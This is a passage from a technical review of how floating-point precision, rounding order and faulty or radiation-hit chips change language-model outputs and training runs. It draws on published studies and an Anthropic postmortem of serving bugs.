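| Ordinary model, AIME'24 | 1.7 | 0 | 0 | 211 | 48 | 0 |
| Ordinary model, MATH500 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 53 | 15 | 0 |

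The paper's abstract describes the largest figures as a variation of up to 9% in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens in length. These figures are standard deviations, so the gap between the best and worst settings must be larger. Part of the contrast in length between the two models comes from the test's output limits, which were 32,768 tokens for the reasoning models and 2,048 for the ordinary ones.

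The 9.2-point figure for accuracy is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. A model with an even chance of solving each problem independently would show a standard deviation of 9.1 points by chance. The other reasoning model had a spread of 4.6 points in BF16 and 6.0 in FP16, so this test is too small to rank the two 16-bit formats reliably. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the spread in BF16 was between 0.8 and 1.6 points for all four models, still enough to reverse the order of two models whose scores differ by a point.

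The texts changed much more often than the scores. On MATH500, the reasoning model in the table gave different outputs across the 12 settings for 99.6% of problems in BF16 and 86% in FP16. For FP32, the paper gives 2.2% in one place and 5.8% in another.

Yuan and colleagues give only weak evidence for their claim that low precision also makes scores less reliable when a model samples its tokens at random. They averaged 64 random attempts at each AIME'24 problem and compared the averages across six settings. For the reasoning model in the table, the standard deviation of these averages was 0.37 points in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32. Random sampling alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 1.1 points, so rounding may have contributed nothing.

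### The same model in BF16 and FP16

Changing the number format has a similar effect to changing the hardware. Du and colleagues ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, on 100 school mathematics problems in both BF16 and FP16, and the two formats produced identical text for 41 of them (95% confidence interval 32% to 51%). On two programming tests of 100 problems each, 36% and 30% of the texts were identical. All runs used the same processor and generated at most 256 tokens.

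Further tests ruled out several other explanations. Repeated runs in the same format matched bit for bit, so random variation between runs was not the cause. Two runs entirely in FP32 also agreed on every prompt. In the final test, the weights stayed in BF16 and only the arithmetic differed, with BF16 in one run and FP32 in the other. The generated texts agreed on 42% of prompts, almost the same as before, so the coarse rounding of BF16 arithmetic is enough to account for the differences.

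Larger models were no more consistent. Across models with 1.1 to 7 billion weights, the two formats gave different texts on 49 to 100% of prompts, and the figure for Qwen2.5-3B was 82%. Qwen2.5-7B differed from the first token on every prompt, which the paper links to the model's training in BF16. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and Xu's finding that FP16 changed only 3 of 500 first tokens in the same model. A fault in how one program runs the model in FP16 could explain the discrepancy, so the 100% figure is not a good measure of ordinary rounding.

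### Whether this is chaos

Two recent papers describe these effects as chaos. In the strict sense, a system is chaotic if even the tiniest difference between two starting states grows exponentially on average while the states themselves stay within a limited region. After t steps, a difference that starts at d₀ has grown to about

d₀ · e^(λt),

where λ is the Lyapunov exponent, the rate at which nearby paths separate. Chaos requires λ to be positive. It is not enough that two paths end up far apart, since a ball on a ridge can roll into either of two valleys after a slight push without being chaotic.

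Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, added tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt and measured the effect on the last layer before the logits. They worked mostly in FP32, with Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They describe three regimes:

- The smallest changes, below about 10^−10 in one detailed example, had no effect at all because rounding erased them.
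- Somewhat larger changes left the output constant over long stretches, broken by sudden jumps. They call this regime chaotic.
- Much larger changes, such as 0.1, had roughly the effect that calculus predicts, and rounding hardly mattered.

Lower precision shifted these regimes towards larger changes, and higher precision shifted them towards smaller ones.

Rounding produces flat stretches and jumps in any program, since a rounded number stays the same until its exact value crosses the midpoint between two adjacent representable numbers. The jumps were also tiny, and the output never moved more than 0.0004 from where it started in three of the four combinations of model and test, or more than 0.015 in the fourth. The paper measures instability by dividing each change in the output by the change in the input. The median of this ratio was 0, while its mean ranged from about 260,000 to 8.8 million.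 If the output jumps by 0.0001, the ratio is a million for an input step of 10^−10 and 100 million for a step of 10^−12. A large ratio therefore partly reflects how small an input step the researchers used.

The margins hardly moved either. They averaged between 0.5 and 1, and in three of the four combinations the lowest margin matched the average to four decimal places. These perturbations were therefore far too small to change the typical token in FP32. BF16 rounds about 65,000 times more coarsely, so its errors can change tokens across a much wider range of margins.

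Islam and colleagues also adjusted the input until the top two logits were almost equal, then mapped which token ranked first as the input changed by up to 10^−8 in two directions. About 16% of neighbouring points on these maps had different top tokens, and the regions sharing a top token were split into some 800 separate pieces. This fragmentation is expected, because rounding error alone decides the top token when the logits are that close. The maps don't measure how often a model reaches such a near-tie.

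Another experiment by Islam and colleagues suggests that the underlying function is smooth. In one direction, exact calculus gave a sensitivity of 615, while a single measurement with rounding gave more than 900. Averaging 100 measurements with a little added noise gave about 600. They also claim that numerical instability explains failure rates of 23 to 31% that others had reported for groups of cooperating AI agents, but they did not test this.

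Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, tried to measure Lyapunov exponents directly. They added small random changes to the numerical representation of a prompt and tracked how far the internal states of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights diverged as it wrote. In about 90% of cases, the difference remained small, and could even shrink, for as long as both runs chose the same tokens. The estimated exponent was negative during that period and became positive when a token differed and the runs separated in one jump. They concede that exponential curves generally fit these data poorly, and that the exponent cannot be robustly estimated overall because tokens are discrete.

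Choosing a token can also remove a small error. If both runs choose the same token, the next step receives exactly the same input token in each, and the error survives only in the keys and values stored for earlier tokens. Jaca and colleagues showed this by limiting how far back the model could attend. With a window of intermediate length, the runs never separated, because identical new tokens filled the window before the altered prompt could change any of them. With full attention, the error persisted and the runs separated later.

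The number of tokens generated before two texts diverge is a better test of whether errors grow. If errors grow exponentially, making the initial error one eighth as large should delay the divergence by a fixed number of tokens. If errors don't grow, and change a token only when the top two candidates have nearly equal scores, the same reduction should make each token about one eighth as likely to change, so the texts should take about eight times as long to diverge.

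Yuan and colleagues' results allow a rough test of whether each eightfold increase in precision delays the first difference between answers by a fixed number of tokens. FP16 is 8 times as precise as BF16, and FP32 is 8,192 times as precise as FP16. On AIME'24, the reasoning model's answers first differed after an average of 46 tokens in BF16 and 430 in FP16, a delay of 384 tokens. At that rate, the FP32 answers should have first differed after about 2,100 tokens. None of them differed at all, although this model often writes many thousands of tokens on such problems. On the hardest programming test, the same calculation predicts a first difference after about 960 tokens in FP32, but only 24% of the answers differed, after an average of 5,808 tokens.

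These results count against steady exponential growth. The thin-margin account fits them much better, so "unpredictable at near-ties" describes the evidence better than "chaotic". The account also explains why a change can stay invisible for hundreds of tokens and then alter the rest of the text. The fit isn't exact, since the simplest version of the account would predict almost no separations in FP32.

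### Different wording and different answers

When rounding differences change the generated text, the new text is often just as good. If one version says Feynman was born in Queens and another says New York City, both are true, because Queens is part of New York City. Du and colleagues compared the programs that Qwen2.5-3B wrote in BF16 and FP16 on a programming test. The two programs were identical for only 26.2% of the problems, but for 97.6% of the problems they either both passed the tests or both failed.

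Mathematics was more sensitive. The same model solved 27 of 100 school problems in BF16 and 28 in FP16, but it solved nine only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so 19 results changed while the total score moved by one point. Llama-3.2-3B, which solved 66% of the problems with a better-suited prompt format, changed between right and wrong on only 2%. This is probably because a model that solves a problem reliably can do so in several wordings, but two models are too few to establish this. Digits were also eight times as common among the changed tokens as expected, and a changed digit is more likely to spoil an answer than a changed word.

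These results show no sign that rounding differences between 16-bit runs make answers worse on average. As with mild quantisation, about as many answers become correct as become incorrect. Someone who sees only one answer to a difficult problem may still get a wrong answer where another server would have given the right one.

Rounding differences can do more serious harm during training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. One program usually writes the answers and another updates the weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. In a post, Thinking Machines Lab described training a model with eight billion weights without correcting for this mismatch, and its reward collapsed partway through. Training ran smoothly when a standard correction accounted for the mismatch or when the two programs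 produced identical bits. The post shows only one run of each kind.

### What repeatable text costs

Thinking Machines Lab made text repeatable on a server by fixing the order of every sum, whatever the batch size. To add up 1,000 terms in an attention layer, for example, its program always uses blocks of 256, 256, 256 and 232, whereas an ordinary program might use four blocks of 250 one time and different blocks the next. With the order fixed, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for serving language models, adopted the same approach.

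A fixed order doesn't guarantee the same text on a different type of processor or in a different number format. Higher precision helps with both because it reduces the rounding errors. The table compares the main remedies.

| Remedy | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order of addition (Thinking Machines Lab) | 1,000 of 1,000 texts identical on one server | 1,000 short requests took 42 to 55 seconds instead of 26 |
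| FP32 throughout (Yuan and colleagues) | Few texts differ across 12 hardware settings | About twice the memory and time of BF16 |
| Weights in BF16, arithmetic in FP32 (Yuan and colleagues) | Fewer than 3.4% of texts differ | 34% less memory than FP32 throughout |
| FP32 arithmetic for models stored in BF16 and FP16 (Du and colleagues) | Identical texts rise from 41% to 88% | 38% more time and about twice the memory |
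| FP32 for the final layer, at near-ties only (Du and colleagues) | Identical texts rise from 41% to 63% | Less than 4% more time |

The remedy in the table that needs the least computation recalculates the logits in FP32 only when the margin is below 0.001, which happens at about 1% of tokens. Recalculating them at every token took 2.5 times as long and produced slightly fewer identical texts (60%), because it also changed some choices the two formats had already agreed on. The selective version gave no benefit when the server handled eight or more requests together, and almost none when one of the two models ran all its layers in an 8-bit format.

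Researchers who only need a reliable score can avoid most of these drawbacks. Yuan and colleagues recommend drawing tokens at random, running each test several times, and reporting the average with its margin of error. Anyone who has to reproduce a specific text, for example to audit a decision, needs to record the prompt, number format, software version, processor type and batch size, or use a program that fixes the order of addition.

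## Errors on chips in service

A faulty chip can give wrong results, not just the rounding differences that occur on chips that work as designed. Records from data centres show that a few defective chips make errors again and again, often in the same bit positions. The experiments that injected bit flips mostly treated such faults as random and every bit as equally likely to flip.

### Where the errors come from

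A high-energy particle can cause a soft error by flipping a bit without damaging the chip, so the same calculation comes out right the next time. Other errors come from the chip itself. Computer Architecture Today, a blog on chip design, lists three causes of silent data corruption in data centres: manufacturing defects that testing missed, defects that develop with age, and slight differences in timing between chips of the same design.

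A signal has to reach the end of its path before the clock ticks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* explains that a small delay goes unnoticed on a short path but can cause a malfunction on a long one. Suppose the clock ticks every 1,000 picoseconds and a signal needs 950. If ageing slows the circuit by 6%, the signal arrives after 1,007 picoseconds, and the chip may record the old value. A signal that needs only 500 picoseconds still arrives in time. A lower supply voltage also slows circuits. A gradual slowdown causes no error until a signal arrives too late, just as a token doesn't change until its margin runs out.

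According to Meta (2025), engineers reduced bit flips from soft errors to one fault per million devices, but silent data corruption now occurs at about one fault per thousand devices, often because of defects in the silicon. If these figures are right, experiments that flip random bits simulate the rarer kind of fault.

### What error-correcting memory misses

Standard error-correcting memory can repair one flipped bit in a word and detect two, but it protects a number only after the processor has computed it. If a faulty processor adds 2 and 2 and gets 5, the memory stores 5 with matching check bits, and every later memory check passes.

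Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested more than a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months, and describe this gap in *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population* (2023). They also found errors that flipped several bits at once, which can be more than the check bits can repair.

Checksums, which programs use to verify larger blocks of data, have the further weakness that a faulty processor can miscalculate them. One processor at Alibaba sometimes did this, so the application treated good data as corrupt and kept repeating its requests. Engineers needed weeks to find the cause.

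### How often operators find faulty chips

Wang and colleagues found that 3.61 of every 10,000 processors caused silent data corruption. Tests before the machines entered service caught 3.262 of these, and regular tests in service caught the other 0.348. Rates for different processor designs ranged from 0.082 to 9.29 per 10,000, and newer designs did not have lower rates.

*Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google, and Meta reported hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines. These are rates of defective hardware, not of errors, and a single defective processor can produce one wrong result a day or hundreds a minute.

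*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites two 2024 reports on how often silent data corruption occurred during training runs. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 graphics processors. Google estimated that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was being trained.

| Operator | Reported rate | What it counts |
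|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, all tests | 3.61 per 10,000 | Processors found faulty over 32 months |
| Alibaba, tests in service | 0.348 per 10,000 | Processors that had passed the earlier tests |
| Google, 2021 | A few per several thousand | Faulty cores per machine, no period given |
| Meta, 2025 | About 1 per 1,000 | Faults per device, no period given |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 6 in 54 days | Interruptions traced to silent corruption |
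| Google, Gemini | 1 every week or two | Estimated events in the training run |

Visible failures were far more common in the Llama 3 run. *Addressing Hardware Failures and Silent Data Corruption in the AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Krishnamoorthy and Zorian, 2025) reports 466 interruptions in the same 54 days, 419 of them unexpected, or about one every three hours. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) attributes 30% to the graphics processors and the links between them and 17% to their memory. Meta's 2025 account, which still draws on Llama 3, gives a lower hardware share of "over 66%" of interruptions, perhaps because it counts fewer kinds of component.

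The run used about 2,400 processor-years and averaged one unexpected interruption per 6 processor-years and one interruption traced to silent corruption per 400. The second rate is a poor measure of how often silent corruption happened, because it leaves out every case that nobody noticed.

### Whether real faults look like random flips

In experiments with random bit flips, much of the damage came from the top exponent bit, but Wang and colleagues found that real faults rarely hit the highest bits of a number. They studied 27 faulty processors in detail, 19 of which made arithmetic errors. Most of the flips in floating-point results fell in the fraction. In 32-bit results, 80% of the errors changed the value by less than 5%, compared with about 61% if every bit were equally likely to flip. In 64-bit results, 99.9% changed the value by less than 0.02%, compared with 64% under the same assumption.

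Relative errors were larger in integers. About 40% of the errors in 32-bit integers changed the value by more than 100%, partly because many integers are small, so flipping a middle bit can change them by more than their own value.

These measurements suggest that random-flip experiments exaggerate the harm of a typical arithmetic fault, but the measurements may not apply to language models. They come from general-purpose processors, not AI chips, and do not include 16-bit floating point. In BF16, a 16-bit format, flipping even the lowest fraction bit changes a number by about 0.4 to 0.8%.

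Real faults are also less independent than injected ones. Repeating a test on the same faulty processor often flipped the same bits. The argument that errors cancel in a large sum depends on the errors being independent, so it applies less well to a chip that repeats one mistake.

Errors also depended on the chip's temperature and workload. In some cases, their frequency grew exponentially with temperature. One processor failed a particular test only above 59°C, well within its normal range, and ran the test for days without error below that. Another defective core made errors only when the cores around it were busy and heated it up. A third processor failed a test only if a more demanding test had run first. A chip can therefore pass an inspection and still make errors under a heavier load.

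### Training on machines known to be faulty

Ma and colleagues studied real defects instead of artificial bit flips. A cloud provider gave them access to 15 machines that had failed its tests because of silent data corruption. They paired each one with a healthy machine and trained the same language model on both. A compiler fixed the order of every operation, so healthy machines produced bit-for-bit identical results and any difference had to come from a fault.

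They measured the errors at three levels. First, they compared the faulty machine's output from each attention and feed-forward block with the correct output, then substituted the correct one so that errors could not build up. Next, they let errors spread within a training step and compared the gradients, but restored the correct weights after each step. Finally, they let training continue without correction.

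The table shows results for five of the machines. The accuracy column comes from a separate experiment, in which Mistral-7B was fine-tuned to answer multiple-choice questions from the CosmosQA test.

| Machine | Wrong values in attention outputs | Largest gradient error in any step | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | None | None | 90.8% |
| No. 11 | 1 in 35 | 5.1% | 90.6% |
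| No. 10 | 1 in 210 | 1.0% | 90.0% |
| No. 7 | 1 in 470,000 | 0.8% | 90.3% |
| No. 4 | 1 in 260 million | 1.9% | 90.3% |
| No. 6 | 1 in 580 million | 0.4% | 0% |

The machine with the most errors produced a normal model, while a machine with very few errors produced a useless one. On machine 6, the training loss jumped near the end of fine-tuning, too late for the model to recover. The loss jumped similarly on machines 4 and 7, but earlier, and training recovered. The timing and location of errors can therefore matter more than their number.

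On machine 9, the wrong values in one block had an average relative error of almost 10^13, but the gradient error on that machine never exceeded 1.7%. Relative error is the error divided by the correct value, so a modest error in a number close to zero can produce a huge ratio.

When Ma and colleagues trained a model from scratch without correcting the errors, its weights moved steadily away from those on the healthy machine. The loss stayed almost identical, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the errors. On machine 13, the weights matched the healthy machine's for the first 450 steps and then diverged quickly. The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, even though the machines' error rates differed greatly. Ma and colleagues conclude that an error only pushes training onto a different path, and that the shape of the loss surface determines how fast the paths separate.

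Training on a faulty machine can change a model's weights without making the model worse. Changing the order of the training data on a healthy machine altered 6.7% of the answers on CosmosQA. Only one faulty machine, machine 6, altered more than that, and several altered none. Most of the drift therefore resembles ordinary variation between training runs.

The experiment could overstate or understate the harm to a large training run. Each model trained on one machine, whereas a large run averages gradients from many. If one machine in 1,000 has a gradient error of 5%, averaging reduces it to roughly 0.005%. However, the training runs were short and the models small by current standards, so rare but severe failures had little chance to appear. Taking the measurements also reduced the number of errors, because copying data between machines left the chips less busy. Machine 14 produced errors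 at every step when the team corrected only the weights, but only rarely when the team corrected every block.

Averaging does not help if an error produces NaN ("not a number"), the code that floating-point formats use for an invalid result. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one invalid value can spread from a single chip to the whole cluster. Meta describes this as one of the two most common ways that silent corruption derails training. The other is a gradient that is wrong but still within the normal range. Every machine uses it, and training can show an "illusion of progress" for weeks or months. Meta gives no measurements of how often either happens.

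Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed the same range of outcomes in LLaMA models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Faults caused spreading NaNs, brief jumps in the loss or lasting changes to the weights. Repeating the latest training step whenever an update looked suspicious largely prevented the damage, but this method relies on errors being detectable. *TrainSDC* (2026) warns that the largest immediate deviation is not always the most harmful, since some errors fade as training continues while others bias later updates. The results from machines 6 and 11 are consistent with this.

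Checking every calculation is hard. Ma and colleagues found that adding checksums to matrix multiplications did not reliably separate faulty results from correct ones. They recommend repeating part of the work on a spare machine and comparing the gradients.

### AI chips in a proton beam

Google has measured soft errors because it is considering data centres in orbit, where radiation is much stronger than on the ground. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues put Google's Trillium chip in a proton beam while the chip ran memory tests, arithmetic tests and a transformer (*Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, 2025). They measured the dose in rads, a unit of absorbed radiation energy. A shielded chip in the planned orbit would receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission.

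The chip itself proved durable. Its memory began to behave irregularly after 2,000 rads, almost three times the mission dose, and radiation caused no permanent failure up to 15,000 rads, the highest dose tested. Temporary errors were much more frequent:

| Type of error | Average dose per error | Expected number per year in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rads | 7.5 to 10 per chip |
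| Memory error too large to correct | 44 rads | 3.4 per chip |
| System crash | 5,000 rads | 0.03 per chip |

The yearly figures are 150 rads divided by the dose per error. The memory errors stopped the test because error correction detected them. The silent errors came mainly from the chip's logic and its small on-chip memory. The host computer would add a crash or restart about every year and a half.

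At one answer per second, the team expects roughly one silent error per three million answers, which it considers probably acceptable. In training, however, errors can build up, and one chip's error can reach all the others. A run on 16,384 such chips in orbit would have a silent error about every four minutes. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how these errors would affect training. Beals (2025), in *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design*, says Google plans to launch two prototype satellites by early 2027, which could show whether the error rates predicted from the beam test are right.

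### A precision mismatch in a deployed model

Software faults can cause similar trouble on healthy chips. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers in August and early September 2025.

The first fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts. It initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, rising to 16% in the worst hour. The second fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai word or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

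The third fault came from a precision mismatch. Claude's software calculated token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler converted some operations to FP32 to save time. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and sometimes the most probable token disappeared from the list of candidates.

For example, suppose that the most probable token has a probability of 0.501, which BF16 rounds to 0.5. If one step finds this maximum in FP32 and the next keeps only tokens whose BF16 probability is at least that maximum, the best token is discarded, even if the second-best has a probability of only 0.1. Ordinary rounding differences swap tokens that are nearly tied, but this mismatch can remove a token that is far ahead. The network's scores are almost unchanged, and the abrupt failure comes from the program around it.

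Anthropic noticed missing tokens in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025 its engineers fixed the precision mismatch and removed the workaround, which exposed a separate compiler bug that caused the harm that month. The bug affected an approximate method that the program used to find the most probable tokens quickly. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, this method returned completely wrong results.

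The bug was hard to find because it depended on which operations had run before and even on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's standard tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and three overlapping faults led to contradictory complaints. Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the most probable tokens and moved more of the calculation to FP32. It also said it would start running quality tests continuously on the systems that serve users.

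### Sudden failures that people see and small errors that they miss

A crash stops the work at once, so operators notice it, restart from a saved copy and lose only the time since that copy. A small corruption lets the work continue, so any harm it does can spread through later steps or many users' answers before anyone looks for a cause. Claude's ability to recover from mistakes, a form of graceful degradation, made the fault harder to detect.

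The division is not perfect, since the loss jumps that Ma and colleagues saw were silent at the hardware level but sudden in their effect and easy to see on a graph. Most of the gradual drift in the weights did no measurable harm. The worrying case is a slow decline in quality without a jump in the loss. Meta says this happens, but the experiments on faulty machines did not produce a clear example.

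Nobody yet knows the ratio of silent errors to crashes. In the Llama 3 run, six of 419 unexpected interruptions came from silent corruption. In Google's proton-beam tests, silent errors outnumbered system crashes by about 300 to one. The two ratios need not agree, because the beam produced only soft errors. They also differ because Google's tests were designed to catch wrong results, while a training run has no correct answer to compare with.

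Operators publish too little to explain the difference. Wang and colleagues note that Google and Meta withheld exact numbers, possibly for business reasons. Meta gives no time period for its rate of one fault per thousand devices and does not separate AI chips from other hardware. Reported rates also depend on how thoroughly operators test. Meta (2022) reported that tests run alongside normal work found 70% of its faulty processors within 15 days, but only longer tests during maintenance found the other 30%.

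A useful report would give the rates of crashes and silent errors per chip-year for a single fleet, along with the type of chip, its age and the tests used. It would also give the size of each numerical error and the bits affected, so that readers could check whether injected bit flips resemble real errors.

Operators could measure silent errors by repeating a random 1% of training steps on a second set of machines. With the order of addition fixed, working chips would agree exactly, so any mismatch would reveal a fault even if the loss had not changed. This check would take about 100 steps on average to catch a chip that errs at every step. It would catch only 1% of one-off errors, but multiplying the number caught by 100 would estimate the total.
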